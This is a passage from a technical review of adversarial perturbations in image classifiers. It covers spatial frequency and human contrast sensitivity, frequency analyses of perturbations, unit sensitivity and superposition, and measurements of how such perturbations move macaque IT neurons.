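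For a network, the natural measure of spatial frequency is cycles per image. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side. For an eye, the relevant measure is cycles per degree of visual angle, which depends on viewing distance. One centimetre spans about one degree from 57 centimetres away.

A 224-pixel image that spans 8 degrees, a common size in experiments on IT, can contain horizontal or vertical gratings of up to 112/8 = 14 cycles per degree and diagonal gratings of up to about 20. At the centre of gaze, people with good eyesight can resolve high-contrast gratings of up to 50 or 60 cycles per degree, and macaques up to roughly 40 or 50. The image therefore contains nothing too fine for either species. A viewer with a limit of 50 cycles per degree would have to move back until the image spanned about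 2 degrees before its finest stripes blurred into grey.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, so they hold at most 16 cycles, or 2 cycles per degree if they span 8 degrees. A "high frequency" pattern in this dataset can therefore be quite coarse to a human viewer.

### Contrast sensitivity and masking

The contrast of a grating is the difference between its highest and lowest luminance, divided by their sum. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which a viewer can detect the grating, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. The human contrast sensitivity function, which gives sensitivity at each spatial frequency, peaks at around 3 to 5 cycles per degree, where the threshold is about 0.5% or lower in good light. The threshold rises to roughly 1% to 3% at 14 cycles per degree and to 100% at the limit of acuity. The macaque function has a similar shape.

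A grating with an L2 norm of ε, spread equally across the three colour channels of a 224 × 224-pixel image, has an amplitude of ε√2/388. On a mid-grey background, ε = 1 gives a contrast of 0.73% in pixel values. Screens convert pixel values to light along a curve that roughly doubles small contrasts, so the displayed contrast is about 1.6% at ε = 1 and about 4.8% at ε = 3. Most people could therefore probably see an ε = 3 grating on a blank screen at any frequency the image can hold, and an ε = 1 grating at the middle frequencies.

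An adversarial perturbation is harder to see than a single grating of the same length because it spreads over many frequencies and orientations. If its power were equal at every frequency, only 15% would lie between 28 and 56 cycles per image (3.5 to 7 cycles per degree in the 8-degree example). The contrast within that band would be about 38% of the total.

The photograph also helps hide the pattern, through an effect called masking. A pattern is harder to detect when another of similar spatial frequency and orientation lies in the same place, and a strong mask can raise the detection threshold about tenfold. The same perturbation is therefore easier to spot in a clear sky than in fur or gravel.

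Two demonstrations support the explanation that the patterns are hard to see because their contrast is low. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) kept only the high frequencies of ImageNet photographs. The resulting patterns were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixel values to unit variance, so they had been hidden by their faintness rather than their fineness. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show perturbations from the same kind of search at two L-infinity limits. The perturbations are almost impossible to see at 3 grey levels and are obvious noise at 30.

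Neither group measured detection thresholds, though other experimenters have tested whether people can detect perturbations at ε = 1. To separate masking from low contrast, experimenters would need to show people the same perturbation on its photograph and on a blank background.

### High frequency, invisible and non-robust

In photographs, the strength of a grating is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so fine detail is usually faint. Because it is faint, it tends to be both hard to see and easy to cancel with a small perturbation.

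A high-frequency feature can also be robust. Stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 25% and 75% of full brightness have the highest possible horizontal frequency. They are easy to see at 14 cycles per degree, and their L2 length is 0.25 × 388 = 97, so a perturbation of ε = 3 could barely weaken them. If such stripes identified a class, they would be a robust feature of it.

The opposite case is a uniform change in brightness, which has a frequency of zero. Brightening a whole image by one grey level requires a perturbation of length 388/255 = 1.52. If two classes reliably differed in average brightness by only two grey levels, that difference would be a useful, non-robust feature that hardly anyone would notice. Faint random noise may be invisible and rich in high frequencies, but it is not a useful feature because it doesn't predict any label.

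Yin and colleagues found that faint high-frequency patterns in photographs can be useful for classification. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on images with only the high frequencies left reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet. When heavy filtering left only the low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. They suggest that the high-frequency patterns are related to the features in the wrong-label experiment. The filtering shows that these patterns are useful and hard to see, but it does not test whether small adversarial perturbations can undo them.

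In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) make a similar case for CIFAR-10. They split each image into frequencies below and above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 12 cycles per image, they show selected examples that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low frequencies alone, although the low-frequency version looked almost like the original. A network trained only on the low frequencies scored 75.2% on ordinary test images, while one trained only on the high frequencies scored 10.0%, which is chance. The 10.0% is consistent with the 50% on ImageNet because Yin and colleagues filtered the test images too, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on unfiltered ones.

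Wang and colleagues assume, without testing viewers, that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image. For an image 8 degrees across, a cutoff of 12 cycles per image is 1.5 cycles per degree, well within the range that people see easily. If viewers miss frequencies above the cutoff, the likely reasons are low contrast and masking.

### Are adversarial perturbations high in frequency?

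Yin and colleagues used projected gradient descent to perturb every image in a test set, then averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. For a standard network, power was spread about evenly over all frequencies, which is "high-frequency" only in comparison with photographs, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies. For a robust network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

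Adding up the power in each ring of equal frequency makes a spectrum look more tilted towards high frequencies than it is, because outer rings contain more gratings. If a perturbation of a 224-pixel image had a flat spectrum, with equal power in every grating, 5% of its power would lie below 28 cycles per image and 59% between 56 and 112, with a further 21% in still finer diagonal gratings. Shao and colleagues plot their spectra this way, so the rising curves they find for all their networks do not show that the networks prefer fine detail.

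The power spectrum also depends on how the search was run, so a more direct method is to perturb one frequency at a time. Yin and colleagues added single gratings to CIFAR-10 images and mapped the error rate at each frequency. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones. The gratings had a length of 4, which is at least 18 grey levels per value on these small images, so the maps show sensitivity to patterns that people can see.

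Removing high frequencies has not eliminated the vulnerability, which suggests that it is not confined to them. Yin and colleagues note that defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, have failed. Wang and colleagues smoothed a trained network's first-layer filters. Under an attack with an L-infinity limit of about 8 grey levels, this raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% accuracy under the same attack.

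Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies at which adversarial perturbations work best depend on the dataset. They restricted the search for a perturbation to chosen frequencies and measured how often it succeeded. With standard ResNet-18 networks, high-frequency perturbations worked best on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. Shrinking the ImageNet pictures or switching to another architecture did not change the pattern. Networks also needed low frequencies more for ordinary recognition on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet.

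Maiya and colleagues add that low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures are imperceptible when limited to 4 grey levels. They support this with example images rather than a test on viewers.

Later work also found that no single frequency band is responsible, but identified other influences. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that sensitivity varies with the training method and architecture as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports differences between datasets. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026)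 covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

| Work | Systems and images | Most damaging frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | High |
| Maiya and colleagues | Convolutional, TinyImageNet and ImageNet | Low to middle |
| *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Low and high |
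| *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* | Tiny ImageNet | Mainly low |
| Chen and colleagues | Convolutional, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet | Middle and high |
| Chen and colleagues | Vision transformers, same datasets | Low and middle |
| *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Vision-language models | Low and high about equally |

The results for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet appear to conflict, but the studies used different methods. Chen and colleagues computed ordinary perturbations and then blurred the perturbed images by varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter let more detail through, then fell to zero once it let through the perturbation's high frequencies. This shows which frequencies do the damage when a perturbation can use any of them. Maiya and colleagues searched for a new perturbation within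 each frequency band, which shows which bands can do damage at all. An unrestricted search may produce a perturbation that relies on high frequencies even if a search confined to low ones would also have succeeded.

The 2026 result on vision-language models also comes from restricted searches. With 400 samples and a limit of 8 grey levels, low-frequency perturbations succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency ones 82%. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a related class of models, random noise of equal strength did the most harm at the frequencies each model was most sensitive to.

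### Preferred frequencies of units and V1 neurons

Even if perturbations can have any frequency, network units might still favour finer patterns than neurons do. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared the frequencies preferred by network units with those preferred by neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex. They showed networks small patches of grating at ten frequencies, from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image, using ten orientations and ten phases at each frequency. In the layer that best predicted V1 responses, they found the frequency that gave the central unit of each channel its highest average activation.

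The comparison data came from earlier recordings of 101 cells in the part of macaque V1 that serves the centre of gaze. Of these, 76 preferred frequencies between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree, and only 4 preferred 8 or more. A large share of the networks' units preferred the highest frequency tested.

Kong and colleagues scored the match as 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so a perfect match scores 1. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.763, and a robust one, trained with ε = 3, scored 0.817. For ResNet-18, the scores were 0.771 and 0.790. Across 40 networks, the score correlated moderately with accuracy on perturbed images (R = 0.54). Adversarial training therefore makes units more like V1 neurons, but many units in robust networks still prefer the finest gratings.

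This comparison depends on an assumed visual angle for the image, because a network has no viewing distance. Kong and colleagues took each image to span 6.4 degrees, which makes 56 cycles per image equal to 8.75 cycles per degree. If the image spanned twice that angle, every unit's preferred frequency in cycles per degree would halve, and the most common preference among units would fall in a range that many V1 cells prefer. The tests stopped at 56 cycles per image, half the highest frequency that a 224-pixel image can hold, so units that prefer finer gratings would count as preferring 56.

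The data are compatible with a visual system that gives less weight to fine detail than networks do. Kong and colleagues suggest that vision resists small perturbations partly by ignoring high frequencies, but "ignoring" is too strong, since 8.75 cycles per degree is far below the limit of human and macaque acuity. A cell's response peaks at its preferred frequency, but it also responds more weakly to nearby frequencies.

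Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, analysed networks trained on V1 recordings as well as labels. One learned to represent images as similar when mouse V1 responds to them similarly, and another learned to predict responses in monkey V1.

Frequency preference was measured in two ways. The half-power frequency, in cycles per pixel, is the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. It would be about 0.40 for a flat spectrum. The reversal frequency comes from hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. It is the cutoff between the two at which the network is equally likely to assign either picture's label, expressed as a fraction of the highest horizontal frequency. A lower value means a stronger preference for low frequencies.

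| Network | Average smallest successful perturbation (grey levels, L-infinity) | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, labels only | 1.34 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18 with mouse V1 | 3.09 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, labels only | 1.93 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19 with monkey V1 | 2.64 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

The mouse data made the network much more robust and clearly shifted it towards low frequencies. The monkey data raised the size of the smallest successful perturbation by 37% but barely changed the half-power frequency, and that change was well within the variation between images. A preference for low frequencies is therefore unlikely to explain all the improvement, and Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues speculate that monkey V1 also encodes other kinds of robust features.

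The difference between the species is consistent with their eyesight and the size of the images in each experiment. Mouse V1 cells prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree and the mice saw images 67.5 degrees high, so the preferred frequency was 2.7 cycles per image. The monkeys' preferred frequency was 2.43 cycles per degree and their images spanned 6.7 degrees, which gives 16.3 cycles per image.

### The band that people use to recognise objects

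People can see a wide range of spatial frequencies but seem to depend on a narrow range to name objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The photographs were grey, with contrast reduced to 20%, and most had noise added in one of seven frequency bands. For each band, the experimenters found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50%.

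Noise disrupted people mainly between 28 and 56 cycles per image. This band is one octave wide, meaning its upper frequency is twice its lower one. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise that did not affect people could still disrupt a network. Adversarial training widened the band, and a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 1 had the widest.

That last result seems at odds with the finding that robust networks favour low frequencies. The low contrast of the test images may partly explain the discrepancy. Yin and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images from 85.7% to 55.3% after adversarial training. A network that already classifies low-contrast images poorly may be easy to disrupt with noise at almost any frequency.

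Shao and colleagues tested whether using the human band, or lower frequencies, makes a network robust. They first studied networks whose penultimate layers had been aligned with human brain scans from seven visual areas. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation power between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

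They then trained new networks to favour particular bands by scrambling the positions of the gratings outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images. This destroys the shapes those gratings form but keeps their strength. Networks that learned to favour the human band were less robust than ordinary ones, and more scrambling reduced their robustness further. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly or not at all, even though it changed the networks' frequency use far more than alignment with brain scans had. Shao and colleagues propose that the scrambling taught networks which frequencies to use, but not which patterns within those frequencies the brain relies on.

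## How a small pattern moves a network unit, and which units it moves

How much a perturbation affects a unit depends on how closely it follows the unit's own weights and how much photographs vary in the same direction. No single band of spatial frequencies accounts for the perturbations that fool networks.

### One linear unit

A linear unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. For any image, adding a perturbation δ changes the unit's response by w·δ = ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. The change is largest when δ points along w, so the best perturbation is a faint copy of the weights. If its length is ε, it changes the response by ε‖w‖₂, while a random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by about 1/388 of that.

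The squared cosines of the angles between a perturbation and n perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random perturbation is no more likely to point along one axis than another, so each squared cosine averages 1/n and a typical cosine is about 1/√n, which gives the 1/388. About one random perturbation in 10,000 reaches at least 1% of the maximum, and about one in 100 trillion reaches 2%.

The loss comes from cancellation. Suppose all the weights have the same size but differ in sign. The best perturbation shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down to match the sign of its weight, so all 150,528 contributions add up. If the directions of the shifts are random instead, nearly all the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically only as large as 388 of them.

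### Layers, thresholds and random noise

Most convolutional networks set negative values to zero after each layer, so a unit deep in the network is not linear. But as long as no value crosses zero, the network computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums. The unit therefore behaves near a given photograph like a linear unit whose weights are its gradient g(x) at that photograph, and a small perturbation can change its response by about ε‖g(x)‖₂. These weights differ between photographs, so a pattern that changes the unit's response to a photograph of a dog may have little effect on its response to a teapot. A larger perturbation pushes some values across zero and changes the gradient, so the search takes many small steps.

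Depth can also amplify the change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how far adversarial perturbations moved each channel of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, relative to the channel's response to the unaltered image. With an L-infinity limit of 1 grey level, the average ratio rose from 0.47 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.08 in the thirteenth and last. In an adversarially trained copy, the ratios were 0.06 and 0.11. By contrast, the effect of random noise on the standard network peaked in the third layer, dropped sharply and then grew again.

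Accuracy shows the same contrast. The network labelled 91.1% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial perturbations limited to 2 grey levels reduced this to 20.6%, while random noise with a standard deviation of about 10 grey levels reduced it only to 82.7%.

For an exactly linear unit, an experimenter could work out the adversarial sensitivity from random noise by multiplying the typical change in response by 388. In a deep network this fails once the perturbation is large enough to change the gradient. Neurons pose a further problem because their responses to the same image vary. Suppose the worst perturbation changes a site's response by one standard deviation of its responses to photographs, and the response to a single image varies by the same amount between showings. A random perturbation of equal length would change the response by about 0.003 standard deviations. An experimenter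 would have to show each image about 300,000 times to shrink the standard error to the size of that change.

### What dividing by the spread does

Normalised sensitivity is the largest response change at a given ε, divided by σ, the response's standard deviation over clean images. For a linear unit this is ε‖w‖₂/σ. Since σ equals ‖w‖₂ times s, the standard deviation of the photographs along the direction of w, ‖w‖₂ cancels and leaves ε/s. A linear unit therefore has high normalised sensitivity when photographs vary little along the direction of w. Features A and B from the earlier two-value example have s = 5 and s = 0.5, so at ε = 0.5 their normalised sensitivities are 0.1 and 1.

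Dividing by σ can distort a comparison between units and neurons when their responses have differently shaped distributions. A unit that gives 0 for 99% of photographs and 10 for the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, so a perturbation that raises its response from 0 to 5, halfway to its maximum, scores 5. If a neuron's responses follow a normal distribution, its strongest 1% of responses to photographs average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a perturbation that raises its response from the mean to halfway to that level scores only 1.3.

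Units that barely vary over photographs are a more extreme case, since even a trivial change scores highly when σ is close to zero. A narrow set of clean images also gives a smaller σ and a higher score. For a neural site, variation between showings of the same image inflates σ and lowers the score, unless the experimenters average over many showings.

Guo and colleagues found that perturbations moved units in the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten standard deviations on average. Whatever the distribution of a unit's responses, at most 1% of photographs can produce a response that far from its mean. The perturbations therefore drive a typical unit to values that photographs rarely or never produce.

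### A few units or most of them?

That average comes from attacking each unit separately. Several studies instead altered images to change the network's label, and they generally found that a minority of units were most responsible for the change.

Zhang and colleagues defined a channel's sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its responses to clean and perturbed images. In VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-18, roughly the top 10% of channels in a layer were much more sensitive than the others. When attacks were aimed at different wrong labels, the most sensitive channels in the early layers stayed much the same, while those in the late layers depended on the target. The measure does not correct for scale, so a channel with large values ranks high even if its change is small relative to its normal range.

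Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, used the word "sensitivity" for something else, namely how little a unit's value must change to alter the label. For a penultimate unit i this has an exact solution:

Δ(i, x) = (score of the current label − score of the other label) / (weight from i to the other label − weight from i to the current label)

A small Δ means that the classifier depends heavily on the unit, but not necessarily that a small change to the image can move the unit. To test whether it can, Suri and Evans took the output the network would give if unit i alone changed by Δ, and searched for a perturbed image that produced that output. They also tried this with each of the 16 most sensitive units in turn and counted a success if any attempt changed the label. The table gives success rates with L2 limits of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

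| Network | Ordinary search | One unit | Best of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 97.8% | 33.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 34.8% | 9.4% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, robust | 58.3% | 30.4% | 47.3% |

The 96.1% shows that one unit's weights are enough to define a good target. This is a weaker result than showing that a single unit can make a ResNet-50 fail, because the search matched the network's output and did not hold the other units fixed.

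In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) ran a clean image and its perturbed version through the first layer. They then replaced a few channels of the clean output with their perturbed counterparts, leaving the others unchanged, and passed the result through the rest of the network. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the most damaging three of the 16 channels cut accuracy by 98%, whereas most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. In a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing the most damaging four of 32 channels cut accuracy by more than half.

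These figures depend on the attack. With perturbations from two other methods, Coppola and Lee had to replace nearly all the channels to do comparable damage, although the ranking of the channels hardly changed.

A channel's rank also correlated with the L2 norm of its kernel, the set of weights in its filter. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights magnify the perturbation. This explanation corresponds to the ε‖w‖₂ term for the linear unit and has the same limitation, because larger weights magnify the photograph equally. Many networks also rescale each channel after the filter, so doubling the kernel during training need not change the input to later layers. The correlation may instead reflect which filters training makes large. The result comes from the first layers of three networks, far from the penultimate layer that researchers compare with IT.

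In later layers, attacks mostly move the units that identify objects. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, ranked units by how much the score for a class fell when they silenced each one. Across five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, successful attacks lowered the activations of units that mattered for the true class and raised those of units that mattered for the wrong one. Other units barely changed. When an attack failed, activations fell in all groups of units. Masking the units that were unimportant for the predicted class improved such networks' robustness by only 2.6 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10. This analysis did not include standard networks, which may behave differently.

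The apparent conflict with the ResNet-50 average therefore arises mostly because the perturbations had different goals. A perturbation meant to change the label needs to move only the units that influence that decision. One optimized to move a single unit can do so whether or not the classifier uses that unit, and this seems to work for most units in a standard network.

### When one unit responds to both an object and a faint pattern

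A highly sensitive unit can respond to a visible object as well as to a faint pattern, so "tuned to a non-robust feature" may describe only part of its response. Suppose a unit adds the two scaled features from the earlier example, A/5 + B/0.5. Over photographs, A and B contribute equally to its variation, and someone looking at the photographs that activate it most would see plenty of A. But the unit's weights on the raw values are 0.2 for A and 2 for B, so the most effective perturbation goes almost entirely into B, which supplies 99% of the change. At ε = 0.5, the unit's normalised sensitivity is 0.58, between the 0.1 of A alone and the 1 of B alone.

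Such a unit detects a visible object by one test and a non-robust feature by another, and both descriptions are correct. The faint pattern may instead be a quirk of one trained network and correspond to nothing in photographs, like the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool a single network. High normalised sensitivity cannot distinguish such a quirk from a useful feature such as B. A better test is to check whether the pattern also moves the matching unit in a retrained copy of the network, and whether its natural strength in photographs helps to predict the label.

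Attempts to remove sensitive units suggest that many of them are mixed. Zhang and colleagues gradually turned down the most sensitive 10% of channels in VGG-16. At 95% of normal strength, the network was slightly more robust than one with the same number of other channels turned down, and no less accurate on clean images. At about 70%, its accuracy on clean images collapsed, while the comparison network could still classify. Suri and Evans tried to gain robustness by deleting sensitive units, but no amount of deletion helped. Deleting the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3.

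If these units had carried only fragile patterns, removing them should have made the networks more robust, though less accurate. Both experiments are confounded, because their measures favour units with a large influence on the output, and removing such units tends to be damaging anyway.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a ResNet-18 unit that is most active over a cat's face. After a perturbation that changes the label to "dog", the active region no longer covers the face, although the picture looks the same. The unit is also active over the face in most of the other cat photographs shown, but it is only one example, chosen by the researchers.

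### Superposition

Superposition is one possible explanation for why a network builds units that respond to unrelated things. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. A "feature" here is a property the network represents, such as "wheel", and each feature has its own direction in the layer's activation space. A layer with 400 units can have at most 400 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 10,000 features, their directions must overlap, and each unit contributes to many of them.

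Let feature i have strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. Reading out feature j then gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where h is the list of the layer's activations. The sum is called interference. It is usually small because any one image contains few of the features. With 10,000 random directions in 400 units, two directions typically overlap by 0.05. An image with 20 other features at strength 1 would disturb the readout by about 0.05 × √20 = 0.22.

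A perturbation can instead change thousands of features by tiny amounts, increasing or decreasing each one so that every change pushes the readout in the same direction. The readout is a linear unit with a weight of 1 on its own feature and about 0.05 on each of the 10,000 others, so its weight vector has length √(1 + 10,000 × 0.05²), or about 5.1. If every feature is equally easy to change, the overlap makes the readout about five times as sensitive as it would be if the features had separate directions.

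Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. On their account, perturbations look like noise because they combine many unrelated features whose directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis explain the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues similarly, since each perturbation would contain traces of features that are useful in ordinary photographs.

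Gorton and Lewis's main test used small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when most features are absent from most inputs. Across 30 networks trained on data of varying sparsity, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip when pairs of features shared a direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and interference in a standard network was about twice that in a robust one. But robust networks were often more robust than their degree of packing predicted, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor. Which features overlap may also matter.

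Researchers cannot directly set or exactly measure the amount of superposition in a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the network was more robust. Perturbations from projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

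Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. A robust network's activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild. An unusual activation may need many dictionary entries just because the dictionary was trained on ordinary activations.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap by narrowing the layer before the classifier. They began with an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after every perturbation. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts found a perturbation that changed the network's answer but not the true class. Narrower layers made such perturbations possible. The perturbations transferred between separately trained networks 98% of the time when the structure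 of the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% of the time when it did not.

The perturbations closely matched a formula for the best perturbation, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But the formula is the gradient of a linear network, so it would hold with or without overlap. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that the formula does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

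Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with two to ten units in the layer before the classifier. A perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlap between the classes' directions predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. The table shows the correlation between overlap and side effects, along with accuracy under perturbations of up to 2 grey levels.

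| Units before the classifier | Correlation between overlap and side effects | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer removed most of the overlap but almost none of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues use the flat last column to argue that the vulnerability is not a side effect of reduced capacity. The same result also counts against any claim that overlap at this layer is the main cause. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, since they did not control for it. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and the evidence supports no more than that.

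No study reviewed here has isolated units that respond only to imperceptible patterns. To identify one, experimenters would have to show that its responses to photographs disappear when they remove the faint pattern but remain when they remove the visible object. If superposition is common, such units may be rare even in a network with many non-robust features, because each feature would be spread over many units and each unit would also respond to things people can see.

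## How far small perturbations move IT neurons

A perturbation computed for one penultimate unit of a standard ResNet-50 changes that unit's response, on average, by more than ten times its standard deviation over photographs. In 2022, Guo and colleagues measured the same quantity in a monkey's IT cortex and found that the IT sites were much less sensitive than the units of a standard network but slightly more sensitive than those of a robust one. This only partly supported many researchers' belief that networks would become robust if they imitated the neurons behind primate vision.

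### A search that runs over six days

Guo and colleagues computed the perturbations on a model of the recorded sites and improved the model from day to day.

1. The monkey held its gaze on a dot while photographs appeared on a screen, and electrodes recorded the responses of its IT sites.
2. The experimenters fitted an encoding model, made of a robust ResNet-50 and a linear map from one of its layers to the recorded sites.
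3. They ran projected gradient descent on the model to find perturbations that should change a chosen site's response as much as possible at a given ε.
4. They showed the perturbed images to the monkey and recorded what the sites actually did.
5. They refitted the model with the new responses included, computed new perturbations, and went round the loop again, for six days in all.

A model fitted only to ordinary photographs may mispredict how small changes to them affect the site's response. A perturbed image that fails to change that response exposes the error, and refitting the model with that result can correct it. Refitting also helps if the recording drifts. Majaj and colleagues acknowledge that the electrodes in their arrays stay in the same place but may not pick up exactly the same neurons every day.

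### Why the result is a lower bound

As with a network unit, the effect of a small perturbation on a site is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the site's true gradient. If the model's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that gradient, the experiment detects only half of the site's sensitivity. Errors in direction can therefore only make a site look less sensitive than it is.

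Noise can make a site look sensitive to a perturbation, because normalised sensitivity uses the absolute size of the change, and the absolute difference between two noisy averages is above zero even when the underlying response hasn't changed. If a site's response to a single image varies between showings as much as its average response varies between photographs, and the monkey sees each image 40 times, a perturbation with no effect would appear to move the site by about 0.18 standard deviations. Choosing the most effective of several perturbations after seeing the data would inflate the figure further.

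Guo and colleagues used an estimator that avoids counting this noise as sensitivity. Researchers usually do this by splitting the image presentations into two parts. They use one part to find which perturbation works best and whether it raises or lowers the response, and the other to measure the size of the change. Noise in the second part is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so it averages out. This matters most at small ε, where the real change may be no larger than the apparent change caused by noise.

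### What the perturbations did

Guo and colleagues measured 21 IT sites. Relative to their spread over clean images, the sites' responses changed about a tenth as much as those of the standard ResNet-50's units at the same perturbation size. The responses of units in two robust networks changed slightly less than those of the IT sites.

A second test compared the changes with each site's category preferences, since IT sites respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. At about ε = 2.5, perturbed images from a category that a site did not prefer drove it as strongly as unaltered images from its preferred category. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by 1.6 grey levels. At ε = 10, the perturbed images produced a mean response of 310 spikes per second, well above the 216 produced by unaltered images from the preferred categories.

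The experimenters also tested whether people could detect the perturbations. At ε = 1, people were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so perturbations of this size can safely be called invisible under the conditions of the test. But the most striking neural effects occurred at ε = 2.5 to 10. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, report from pilot data that perturbations of ε = 5 were below the human detection threshold. Neither result shows that perturbations of ε = 10 are invisible, so the 310 spikes per second at that size can't be attributed to an invisible pattern.

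### A second set of experiments in three monkeys

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same laboratory. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) pursued the harder goal of raising the activity of one IT site without changing that of the other recorded sites. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, typically with about ten sites in each.

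Gaziv and colleagues ran their experimental loop over two days. On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each. Overnight, they fitted a model based on a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 2, the same kind of robust network that Guo and colleagues had used, and computed perturbations for a new set of photographs. On the second day, the monkey saw the clean and perturbed versions in random order, each for a tenth of a second and typically 40 times. They report results, averaged over 50 photographs, for three target sites in a group of seven.

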